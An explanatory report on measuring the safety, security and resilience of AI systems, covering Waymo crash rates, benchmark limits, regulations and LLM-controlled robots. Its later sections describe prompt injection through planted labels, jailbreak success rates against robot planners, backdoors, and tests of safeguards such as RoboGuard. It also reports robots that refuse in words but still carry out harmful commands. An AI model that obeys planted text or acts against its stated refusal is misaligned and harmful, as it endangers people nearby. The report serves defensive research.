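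Hu and colleagues similarly argue that because developers can't guarantee clean training data, they should check an agent's actions before it carries them out. The furniture shop can easily do this for refunds. Before paying, its software can compare the purchase date with the 30-day limit and refuse late claims, whether the wrong rule came from a planted page, a poisoned model or a hallucination. With this check, the shop would have found the attack at the first refused claim instead of two weeks later. A chatbot's general medical advice is harder to check because it has no equivalent of the purchase date, and a reader may act on a poisoned answer before anyone else sees it.

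## What evidence shows that a system is safe, secure or resilient?

Safety, security and resilience each need a separate measure. The furniture shop can test its refund check on a few hundred old claims and count the mistakes to estimate how often the check will fail in ordinary use. The count doesn't measure how much an attacker could steal by searching for a claim that gets through, or how long customers would wait for their money if the payment system broke down.

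### Average harm, worst harm and lost service

For safety, a common measure is expected harm, the total that a system is likely to cause over normal use:

E = N Σ P(x)h(x)

N is the number of uses, and *x* is a situation that can arise in one of them, such as a customer asking about a child's dose. P(x) is the share of uses in which that situation arises, h(x) is the average harm the system then causes, and Σ sums over all situations. A dangerous answer adds little to E if almost nobody asks the question that leads to it.

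For security, it matters much less how often a situation arises in normal use, because an attacker can bring it about on purpose. The measure is the worst harm that an attacker within stated limits can cause:

W = max h(a), for all *a* in A

Here *a* is an attack, h(a) is the average harm it causes, and A is the set of attacks within the limits, such as at most 100 messages and no stolen passwords. "Max" selects the most harmful attack in A.

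Qi and colleagues draw this contrast between the average case and the worst case. They add that past data usually give reasonable probabilities for accidents, but rare surprises remain.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one input in a million. It will give about 1,000 dangerous answers in a billion ordinary uses. An attacker who knows the input can trigger the answer every time. If the developer makes the input half as common in normal use, E falls by half, but W stays the same.

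The result of a security test depends on the limits placed on the attacker, including the number of attempts. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. A claim that a product is secure therefore means little unless it includes the number of attempts the attacker had.

Qi and colleagues note that security researchers often dismiss a defence as soon as a single adaptive attack defeats it. That is reasonable when the aim is to reduce W. But a cheap filter that a determined attacker can bypass may still prevent many accidents, so a developer who thinks only about attackers might wrongly discard it.

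The measure for resilience comes from research on earthquakes. In *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, Bruneau and colleagues (2003) add up the service that a community loses between an earthquake and full recovery. They express service as a percentage, but with a fraction the formula is

L = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

Q(t) is the share of normal service available at time *t*. The disturbance happens at t₀, and service is back to normal at t₁. The integral adds up the missing share over that period, so L is the loss in hours of full service.

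Suppose a fault cuts a service to 40 per cent of normal for two hours, and the operator then restores it at a steady rate over four hours. The loss in the first two hours equals 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 hours of full service. Over the next four, the missing share falls from 0.6 to 0 and averages 0.3, so the loss is another 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 hours. L is therefore 2.4 hours. A complete outage of 2.4 hours would give the same L, though a hospital would probably prefer the partial service.

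L also depends on what counts as service. The furniture shop's assistant gave the wrong refund rule for two weeks. If 5 per cent of its questions were about refunds, it lost 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 days of correct service, or almost 17 hours. A monitor that only checked whether the assistant was replying would have recorded no loss. L leaves out harm to people who don't use the service, such as the drivers who had to swerve around stopped Waymo cars during the San Francisco power cut.

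### Does an attack have a probability?

Safety engineers usually define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Peter Bernard Ladkin argues that this definition doesn't work for security, where probability doesn't belong.

One of his examples is a residual-current device, which cuts off the electricity when current leaks, for instance through a person's body. Suppose experience shows that a certain model of this device malfunctions once a year, and safety analysts accept that rate. An intruder who gets in through the building's smart meter could reprogram the device to malfunction, and do it again the day after someone resets it. The device would then malfunction daily instead of once a year, which nobody could have predicted from its record.

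Ladkin proposes ranking a vulnerability by how many barriers remain between it and harm:

| Level | State of the vulnerability |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody knows about it |
| 2 | Someone knows about it, but nobody has an exploit (a working way to use it) |
| 3 | An exploit exists |
| 4 | There is also a way to get the exploit into this particular system |
| 5 | The exploit is in the system, ready to run |

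Some attacks only misuse a service that the system offers to outsiders. The attacker doesn't have to install anything, so level 3 is the highest level for these attacks. Once an exploit exists, its owner can sell it or give it away, and whether anyone uses it depends on motives and opportunities. Ladkin doesn't think engineers can estimate the probability that, for example, an attacker has just argued with a lover and wants to do some damage. He therefore defines security risk by the vulnerability's level, the type of attack and the severity of the hazard.

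EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, supports his argument. The attack needed only an email, so it reached the highest level for its type as soon as Aim Security had a working demonstration. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw against its customers, so an estimate based on past attacks would have put the risk at zero.

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues tentatively propose measuring security much as engineers measure reliability, but with the attacker's effort in place of time. Such a measure would give the probability of a breach after a given amount of effort, but not the probability that anyone will make that effort.

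Ladkin's objection is stronger against estimates of whether someone will attack, which depend on people's motives, than against estimates of whether an attack will succeed. Engineers can measure the chance of success by attacking the system themselves, at least with the methods they know, and the 63 per cent above is a probability of this kind. Ladkin's ranking also leaves a practical problem when two vulnerabilities have the same level and severity. A manager who can afford to repair only one must judge which one attackers are more likely to use.

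Bloomfield and Rushby use assurance, for both safety and security, to mean a justified claim that failures will be rarer than some limit. But they say that predictions from past performance hold only if the future resembles the past, and that exposure to attackers is one of the things that can make it differ.

### How far must a car drive without a failure?

For accidents, engineers can calculate how much failure-free driving they need. Suppose a car fails at a constant rate of λ per mile and each failure is independent of the others. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a failure is e^(−λn), where e is about 2.718. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, an engineer chooses a distance that a car with rate λ would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing without a failure:

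e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

To show that it fails no more than once per 100 million miles, a car must drive about 300 million miles without a failure. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 30 mph would need more than 11 years to cover that distance. If one failure occurs, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles.

One failure per 100 million miles is close to the rate of fatal crashes in the United States, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at a little over 10 per billion miles. They doubt that the public would accept driverless cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be "nowhere near good enough". Showing that a car met a target 100 times better than human drivers would require about 30 billion miles of driving.

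The same formula applies to attacks. If 300 attempts all fail, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 1 per cent for attempts of the same kind, but not for attacks that use a new method.

Test driving has similar limits as evidence. The test miles have to represent the roads, weather and traffic that the car will meet in service, and someone has to judge correctly whether each trip succeeded. Miles driven before a software update are weaker evidence about the updated car, because the update may have introduced a new fault.

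Aircraft must meet a much stricter limit, about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing a single aircraft for that long would take about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers therefore examine the design and construction closely enough to be confident that the aircraft has few faults or none, and use tests to support that conclusion.

This prior confidence reduces the testing needed. If an engineer knows only that a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, it has about an even chance of running for another *n* without one. But if the engineer was already 95 per cent confident that the system had no faults, it will probably run for another 10*n* without a failure. A test of 10,000 hours can then justify the first 100,000 hours of service, and experience from those hours can justify the next stage. Koopman points out that early users take a greater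 risk under this method. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider the method ethical as long as the estimated risk is acceptable at every stage.

It is hard to say before testing that a machine-learning model probably has no faults, because its behaviour comes from training on examples and nobody understands its internal workings well enough. Developers therefore have to prove more through testing, which is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby want simpler components to guard the model.

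Some researchers try to replace miles of test driving with a small set of carefully chosen situations. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* describes a method that puts a driving system through 118 test cases of 15 seconds each and weights the results to estimate its crash rate on real roads. The tests take less than half an hour of driving in total. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on the choice of cases, and a car can still fail in a situation that nobody thought to include.

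### Waymo's record and the choice of baseline

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough to provide direct evidence about their safety. American companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal government but not how far the vehicles drive, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so researchers can calculate its crash rate.

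The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by the company's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. It compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police records of crashes in the same areas. According to eWeek's summary in *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, Waymo had 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections.

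Waymo has since published figures using the same method. Its *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles to June 2026 and reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, about 3 instead of about 58. These figures haven't been peer reviewed.

For its own comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, studied reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). The researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about a similar crash in an ordinary car. Only 22 per cent of the crashes met this standard, because companies had to report even very minor contact.

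Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval: 60 to 75 per cent). Waymo's cars were 91 per cent less likely to run into the vehicle in front. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo was better or worse. The paper has not yet passed peer review, and the judgement about each crash was subjective, but the result agrees with earlier studies that used other methods.

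Researchers disagree more about the human baseline than about Waymo's crashes. The average human crash rate includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. It is the right baseline for estimating what would happen if robotaxis replaced ordinary driving, but Teoh and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a person driving as well as they could. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for that kind of driving.

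Unreported crashes also affect the baseline. Waymo assumes that human drivers don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes, so it raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles. The rate for its own cars is 0.67, which is 82 per cent lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent. The correction is reasonable, but it is based on national data, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary from place to place.

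Location matters even more. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found a rate of 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the difference, and location probably explains much of the rest, because Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than either baseline, by 90 per cent in Waymo's figures and about 76 per cent in those of Teoh and colleagues.

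Two other objections concern the vehicles. Waymo's cars are newer than the average car and have better brakes and sensors. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that tested whether this mattered by comparing them with only the latest human-driven models. The reduction in injury claims hardly changed, falling from 92 to 90 per cent. Waymo's cars also often drive empty. Nearly half of those in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. This is a real benefit per mile, but not if empty robotaxis add to the traffic.

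None of these comparisons shows whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. By the formula above, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of fatal crashes was below 6 per 100 million miles. The human rate in the same places was about 2.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of covering 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

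There has since been at least one death. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's results in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car, whose driver then fled. The human baseline counts crashes regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one, even though the Waymo car may have done nothing wrong.

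These results apply only to Waymo. For other companies, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes automated vehicles have, which doesn't require mileage data. This comparison can show that a type makes up a smaller share of a company's crashes, but not whether the company's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do.

### Why a chatbot has no equivalent of the mile

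The mile is a fairly good unit of exposure for vehicles, even though a mile on a motorway is not the same as a mile past a school. Everyone counts miles in the same way, and records for human drivers go back decades. Developers of language models have many tests but no comparable unit.

| Type of test | What it measures | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-answer test | The share of prepared requests that get an answer the grader considers harmful | Real users ask different questions, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score |
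| Attack success rate | The share of attempts, or of tasks, in which an attacker gets the result they want | The attacker's skill, the number of attempts and the definition of success |
| Hallucination benchmark | The share of answers, or of separate claims, that are false or unsupported | The difficulty of the questions, and how often the model abstains |

Results are hard to compare, even between tests of the same type. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini 4 Argon's score depended heavily on how many attempts the attacker had. Among the hallucination tests, *SimpleQA* counts wrong answers, while *HalluHard* counts unsupported claims, and one long answer can contain dozens of claims.

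The grader can also be wrong. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that many tests overstated how well jailbreaks worked, because they counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it was vague or useless. Such an answer shows that the guardrail failed, but not that anyone could use the answer to do harm.

A benchmark is valid if its score reflects the ability or risk it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found frequent weaknesses in how they defined and tested what they were meant to measure. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests when comparing models. Without such a test, a small difference between two models' scores may be due to chance.

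A model can get a perfect score on a safety test and still give many dangerous answers in use. If it answers 3,000 health questions without a dangerous mistake, the formula for failure-free driving gives 95 per cent confidence that its rate of such mistakes is below one in 1,000. By OpenAI's count, 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. If each asked one question, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 300,000 dangerous answers a week. To support a rate below one in a million, experts would have to grade three million answers and find no dangerous mistakes, and the questions would have to be a random sample of what people really ask.

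The choice of unit can also make the same model look more or less safe. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous answer per 10,000 conversations, and a conversation has 10 answers on average. Its failure rate is one in 10,000 per conversation but one in 100,000 per answer. Choosing a unit is harder for an agent, because one request can lead to thousands of actions, and a single action, such as deleting a folder, may matter more than all the others.

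A rate also needs a count of the harm. A crashed car leaves damage that somebody will probably report, but the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. Counts from news reports don't solve the problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 autonomous vehicle incidents per million miles driven, but warns that the incidents came from several places while the miles came only from California. For chatbots, outsiders usually have neither a count of harms nor a measure of use.

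A developer can still choose a sensible unit for a narrow product. The pharmacy could count customers who received dosing advice, and have a pharmacist check a random sample of those conversations. If 3,000 conversations contained no dangerous error and the assistant advised 50,000 customers a year, the pharmacy could be fairly confident that fewer than 50 of them would get a dangerous answer. It might decide that 50 is too many, but it would base that decision on its own customers rather than on a score on someone else's questions.

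### What standards and laws require

Standards and laws mostly call for evidence that a manufacturer looked for dangers and dealt with them. They seldom set a limit on E, W or L.

| Rule | What it covers | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ISO 26262* (2018) | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | Hazard analysis, safety requirements, test results and a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) | Voluntary |
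| *ISO 21448* (2022) | Harm from a vehicle function that works as specified but is inadequate | Analysis and tests of known dangerous situations, and a search for unknown ones | Voluntary |
| *ISO/SAE 21434* (2021) | Attacks on road vehicles | Analysis of threats, with ratings for impact and for how feasible each attack is, and a cybersecurity case | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity of new vehicles | A certified management system, proof that the vehicle type has suitable protection, and yearly reports on attacks | In the EU, binding for new types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 |
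| *ISO 10218* (2025) | Industrial robots and their workplaces | Risk assessment, tests of safety functions, and measures against attacks that affect safety | Voluntary |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, including robots | Risk assessment, technical file and protection of control systems against corruption, with outside assessment for some safety components that use machine learning | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
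| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Declared levels of accuracy, and measures against errors, faults and attacks such as data poisoning | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

*ISO 26262* is an exception because it sets a numerical target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours for the most dangerous functions. It sets no such target for software, which doesn't wear out, and instead requires evidence about how engineers designed and tested it.

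*ISO/SAE 21434* comes close to a compromise between Ladkin and his critics. Its feasibility rating can take into account how much time, expertise and equipment an attack needs. An engineer can estimate these without guessing whether anyone will want to attack the car.

Resilience gets the least attention. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggests backup plans, but none of the rules in the table limits how much service a system may lose or how long it may take to recover.

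Article 15 also leaves the provider to choose and declare a level of accuracy. It gives the European Commission the task of encouraging the development of benchmarks, which suggests that lawmakers knew good ones did not yet exist. A provider whose assistant was right 80 per cent of the time could truthfully declare that figure, but would still have to show that it was appropriate for the assistant's purpose.

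The dates in the last row are recent. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as sorting job applications, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Cars are mostly outside these duties because the EU approves them under separate legislation.

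Article 15 applies to systems in high-risk uses, so it doesn't cover a general-purpose language model just because someone could use it that way. The Act's separate duties for developers of such models began to apply in August 2025. All these developers must publish a summary of their training content and have a policy on copyright. Most must also give technical documentation to the companies that build products on their models.

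The Act describes the most capable models as posing systemic risk. Their developers must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Neither of these sets of duties is likely to cover the pharmacy's assistant. The model's developer may have to test for large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, but not for wrong doses on a pharmacy's website. An assistant that only displays approved leaflets is probably not a high-risk system. If it began to diagnose illnesses or recommend treatment for individual patients, it could become a medical device, and the pharmacy or its supplier would then need clinical evidence.

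## What changes when a language model controls a robot or a vehicle?

The pharmacy's assistant only displays text, so a customer still decides whether to take the tablets. If a language model controlling a robot produces a false statement about the room, the robot can act on it within seconds.

### Writing a plan or producing the movements

One of the two main ways engineers connect a language model to a machine is to use the model as a planner. The model receives an instruction and a description of the surroundings, then writes a list of steps chosen from a fixed set of actions, such as going to a place or picking up an object. Conventional software turns each step into motor commands. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides such a robot into a planning module, a translation module that converts the plan into commands, an execution module that includes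 the motors, and a feedback loop that returns the results to the model.

In the second arrangement, a vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces the movements directly. It isn't limited to a predefined list of steps, but its output is harder for other software to check. A program can easily read a plan to put a bottle in the fridge, but it would have to infer the same goal from a series of small arm movements. In a vehicle, a planner might decide to change lanes and leave the steering to conventional software, while a vision-language-action model would set the steering angle itself. Engineers can also combine the two arrangements. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, suggest using a language model for planning and a vision-language-action model for perception and control.

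There is little evidence about how many machines in service work in either of these ways. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, write that consumers can already buy robots controlled by large models, and that such robots work in homes, warehouses and offices. Their source is a 2023 survey, which can't show how common these robots are in 2026. They also cite successful attacks on commercial robots that use language models, so some such products exist. But they think models that produce movements directly fall well short of what consumer products need.

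The evidence of deployment is weaker for vehicles. Ravichandran and colleagues say that planners have brought language models closer to use in self-driving, but this doesn't mean that any car in service uses one. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid move to large-scale deployment, but the sales forecast it cites covers the whole robotics market. The experiments described below took place in simulators and on research robots, so they don't measure failure rates for products in service.

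### "Put the cleaning fluid away"

Suppose a household robot plans its actions with a language model that can interpret images. Two bottles of blue liquid stand on the kitchen counter, cleaning fluid on the left and a sports drink on the right. The family keeps cleaning products in a high, locked cupboard. Someone tells the robot to put the cleaning fluid away, and the model confuses the bottles.

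| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Statement | The model describes the camera image and swaps the names of the two bottles |
| Belief | The robot's software stores the swapped names in its map of the kitchen |
| Plan | The model writes steps for picking up the right-hand bottle and locking it in the cupboard |
| Motion | The controller moves the bottle slowly and keeps away from everyone in the room |
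| Result | The sports drink is in the locked cupboard, and a child can reach the cleaning fluid |

This is a safety failure without an attacker. The model's false description resembles a chatbot's hallucination, but the robot's software treats it as a fact about the kitchen. Ma and colleagues point out that a robot's modules rarely pass on the uncertainty in their outputs. The model may have given one name only a slightly higher probability than the other, but the map records only "cleaning fluid". If the planner also received the uncertainty, it could have the robot look more closely or ask someone.

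In the security version, the model identifies both bottles correctly, but somebody has stuck a label on the cleaning fluid with an instruction to store it in the fridge, and the robot follows it. This is prompt injection through a camera. Ma and colleagues describe research in which models controlling robots often treated text in their surroundings as true, so an attacker could influence a robot without giving it a command. Other researchers used misleading signs to redirect drones and vehicles.

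The robot can't ignore all text, because it may need the label to identify the bottle's contents. A genuine label can also contain instructions, such as "keep upright". One solution is to use the label only to identify the product and have ordinary software choose where each type of product goes. The attacker could then no longer use a printed instruction to send the cleaning fluid to the fridge, but might still do so by printing a false product name.

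The resilience failure begins after the first error. The robot checks the cupboard with the same camera and model, so it again mistakes the sports drink for cleaning fluid and marks the task as complete. The next morning a child asks for the blue drink, and the robot hands over the cleaning fluid from the counter.

The robot needs different evidence, such as a barcode, to notice the mistake. It then has to correct its map and find every earlier action that depended on the wrong name. If nobody has touched the bottles, swapping them takes a minute; if the child has already drunk from the bottle, the robot can only call for help. Stopping is often a good fallback for a robot arm, but here it would have left the cleaning fluid on the counter.

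### The model, the machine and the combination

Ma and colleagues ask whether failures like these come from the language model, the physical system or something else. They attribute jailbreaks, poisoned training data and misleading text to weaknesses in the model. The physical system is vulnerable to older attacks that don't require a language model, such as false satellite signals, sound waves that disturb a motion sensor, and commands that an intruder sends straight to the motors.

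They argue that many other failures come from the combination. One of their examples is an instruction to grasp a fragile glass quickly. The model can understand the request and choose the right glass, but the hand may need to accelerate faster than friction allows, so the glass slips. The result also depends on the state of the world. In the notation of control theory,

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

where s_t is the state at time *t* and a_t is the action. The same push *a* may slide a full bottle a few centimetres but knock over an empty one. A developer therefore can't approve "push the bottle" once and assume that it will always be safe.

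Each part of the robot can also work well and still contribute to a dangerous result. Ma and colleagues describe three layers: one chooses a goal *g* that fits the instruction, a second finds a low-cost path τ to that goal, and a third chooses motor commands *u* that follow the path. In the kitchen example, *g* is to lock away the right-hand bottle. The path is short and the arm follows it accurately, so neither of the later layers has an error to report. Neither τ nor *u* includes the reason for locking up the fluid, which is that it is poisonous.

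This is a useful way to analyse the robot, but the problem is older than language models. It overlaps with much of what Bloomfield and Rushby call system failures, in which parts that meet their requirements interact badly. The categories also depend on what an engineer expects of each part. An engineer who expects a planner to know about friction will call the slipping glass a model failure. Ma and colleagues support their argument with published research rather than a count of accidents, so they can't show which source causes the most harm.

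Huang and colleagues concentrate on attacks on the part of the robot that interprets language and plans, mainly jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injection, and leave out attacks on motor control. This narrower scope lets them match defences to attacks. They recommend checking plans before execution to stop jailbreaks, checking where models and training data came from to prevent backdoors, and checking text, images and network traffic for injections.

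Securing the language model alone doesn't protect a robot from every attack. If a robot sends its requests to a model over the internet, an intruder on the network can replace the model's reply. For example, the model may send a command to stop cleaning, but the robot receives one to continue. Retraining the model wouldn't help, because its original reply was correct. The robot needs a way to verify who sent the command, just as a car needs to verify who sent a software update.

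The two surveys differ in scope but make similar points about defences. Huang and colleagues find that current defences work within separate layers. Some apply formal rules to the plan but don't cover the robot's continuous movement, while others keep the movement stable regardless of the plan. Ma and colleagues likewise want safety requirements that apply across all layers. For the kitchen robot, this could mean keeping the warning "poisonous" attached to the bottle in the map, the plan and the final check.

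### Harmless words in a dangerous room

A language model's training to refuse dangerous requests has some effect when the model controls a robot. When Ravichandran and colleagues directly asked a robot's planner for harmful actions, such as blocking an emergency exit, it complied with only about 1 per cent of the requests. But Huang and colleagues describe models that refuse in words and still produce the commands for the action. The software that runs the commands doesn't check for a refusal.

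Many dangerous requests are also harmlessly worded. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is safe in an open space but not at the edge of a cliff. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an instruction to heat food in a microwave, which becomes dangerous if the container is metal. A filter that checks only the words can't distinguish the safe request from the dangerous one, because the words are the same.

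A safeguard that also checks images of the room can miss a hazard, such as a metal fork on a plate, or raise false alarms by treating every microwave as dangerous. Lu and colleagues trained their safeguard on pairs of images with the same instruction, where only the dangerous detail differed. The safeguard first locates the relevant objects and then judges the risk. Its risk predictions were about 31 and 42 per cent more accurate than those of the two models it was built from, and it raised fewer false alarms.

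A safeguard can detect some dangers only by checking the whole task. If a program checks each step separately, it may allow a robot to put a pan of oil on the hob, switch on the heat and go to clean the bathroom, even though together these steps leave hot oil unattended. *PlanGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a small model that checks complete plans. The model judged about 87 per cent of them correctly.

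The order of steps also affects safety. In tests for *RoboSafe* (2025), robots' planners without a safeguard scored 10 per cent for safe planning and 8 per cent for execution on long tasks with strict rules about order. Robots can also leave hazards behind after a task, like the cleaning fluid on the counter. *CAPSafe* (2026), a test of household tasks in a text-based simulator, found that this happened in a third of the unsafe tasks on average. The simulator gives the model exact information about what is in the room, so none of these failures came from mistaking one bottle for another, but a real robot could make both kinds of mistake.

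### What a conventional monitor can check

A conventional monitor is ordinary software that enforces fixed limits on a machine, such as its speed, its force or its distance from people. Zhang and colleagues use one to prevent collisions. Before the robot moves forward by a distance *d*, the monitor checks that

l(θ) − |d| ≥ D

for every direction θ within a set angle of straight ahead. Here l(θ) is the distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction, as measured by a laser sensor, and D is the required clearance. If the nearest obstacle is 900 millimetres away and D is 200, the robot may move 600 millimetres but not 800.

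Like the furniture shop's refund check, the monitor works whether the cause is a hallucination or an attack, but its protection is narrow. Zhang and colleagues treat turning as safe, which is reasonable for a compact robot with nothing in its hands, but a robot carrying a broom could hit someone by turning on the spot.

Limits on speed and distance can't stop a robot from handing medicine to the wrong person. If it takes a grandmother's heart tablets to her husband, it can still travel slowly, stop at the right distance and hold out the tablets gently, so the monitor detects no fault. Ma and colleagues make the general point that checks on movement can't correct a wrong goal.

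To prevent the mistake, a program must identify both the person receiving the tablets and the person they were prescribed for. A hospital robot could scan a patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging, then compare both with the prescription. People at home don't wear wristbands, so a household robot might have to ask the person's name or let a carer give the medicine.

Zhang and colleagues combined their monitor with a warning to the language model that instructions might come from an attacker, and a record of earlier commands and their results. They tested the three defences in a simulator, where GPT-4o had to guide a small wheeled robot to a red can in a room, and compared this with the same robot without the defences.

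The reported improvements are 30.8 per cent in one set of tests and 325 per cent in another. These figures are hard to interpret because each averages different kinds of measures, such as the number of steps, the amount of computing used and how often the model detected an attack. Huang and colleagues mistakenly cite the 30.8 per cent as an increase in task success. Zhang and colleagues give no rate of unsafe plans, so readers can't tell how much less dangerous the robot became.

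The separate detection rates for each kind of instruction are more useful. With the defences on, the model detected about 30 per cent of openly harmful instructions, up from 25 per cent without them. For subtler instructions that changed the robot's goal, detection rose from zero to 32 per cent. The model still missed more than two-thirds of each kind.

The defences also slowed the robot's decisions. Under attack, the model took about 5.6 seconds to respond without them and between 6.6 and 7.1 seconds with them. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers more than 10 metres in 6.6 seconds. A response time this long may be acceptable when a robot is looking for a can, but the language model is too slow to avoid someone who steps in front of the robot, so a faster monitor still has to do that.

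### RoboGuard

Ravichandran and colleagues designed a safeguard called RoboGuard to check the meaning of a plan as well as its movements. The robot's designer first writes general rules, such as not to harm anyone. A second language model reads these rules and the robot's map, but not the user's instructions, so a user can't address a jailbreak to it. It turns each rule into a precise condition φ for the current surroundings, such as staying out of the area where a person is standing. The combined requirement is

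φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

where ∧ means "and". Ordinary software then compares the plan with φ_safe. If the plan breaks even one condition, the software replaces it with a plan that meets all of them. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies φ_safe. The proof doesn't guarantee that the second model wrote the right conditions.

Researchers tested RoboGuard with a GPT-4o planner on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including driving into a person, blocking an exit and entering a dangerous area. Each attack method had 210 trials in simulated buildings and outdoor areas. The table shows how often each method led to an unsafe plan.

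| Request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful request in a standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Jailbreak that another language model refined in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Jailbreak refined with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The researchers then repeated part of the test on a real wheeled robot. All the refined jailbreaks succeeded without RoboGuard, and none did with it. This test was smaller, with 35 harmful requests, and the researchers think the simulated situations were harder.

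RoboGuard let the robot complete all ten safe tasks, such as finding an object or inspecting a harmless area. If ten randomly chosen tasks all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The test therefore gives little information about how often RoboGuard would interrupt ordinary housework.

Most of the remaining failures came from conditions that the second model missed, for instance because it failed to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. In the kitchen, it would have approved the plan even with a condition that cleaning fluid must go into the locked cupboard, because the map labelled the sports drink as cleaning fluid.

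An independent test found much weaker protection. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six safeguards against five kinds of attack, using 300 dangerous tasks in simulated homes, with risks such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. With GPT-4o as the planner, the harm occurred in the simulator in 47.7 per cent of runs without a safeguard and 23.9 per cent of runs with RoboGuard.

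The two tests measured different things, since a robot can make a dangerous plan and then fail to carry it out. Household tasks also involve a wider range of hazards than the seven behaviours in the original test. Even the smaller benefit is uncertain, because RoboGuard intervened in only about 18 per cent of runs, too few to explain the whole drop of 24 percentage points. Part of the drop probably had another cause, such as variation between runs.

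Some other safeguards did slightly better. EMBGuard, a model trained to recognise physical dangers, reduced harm to 19.6 per cent when it read only the text of the plan. When it also received the robot's camera image, harm rose to 31.2 per cent, even though the image should reveal dangers that the text leaves out. Wang and colleagues suggest that simply adding an image can dilute the signs of danger in the text. Their result is a good reason to retest a safeguard whenever a developer gives it more information.

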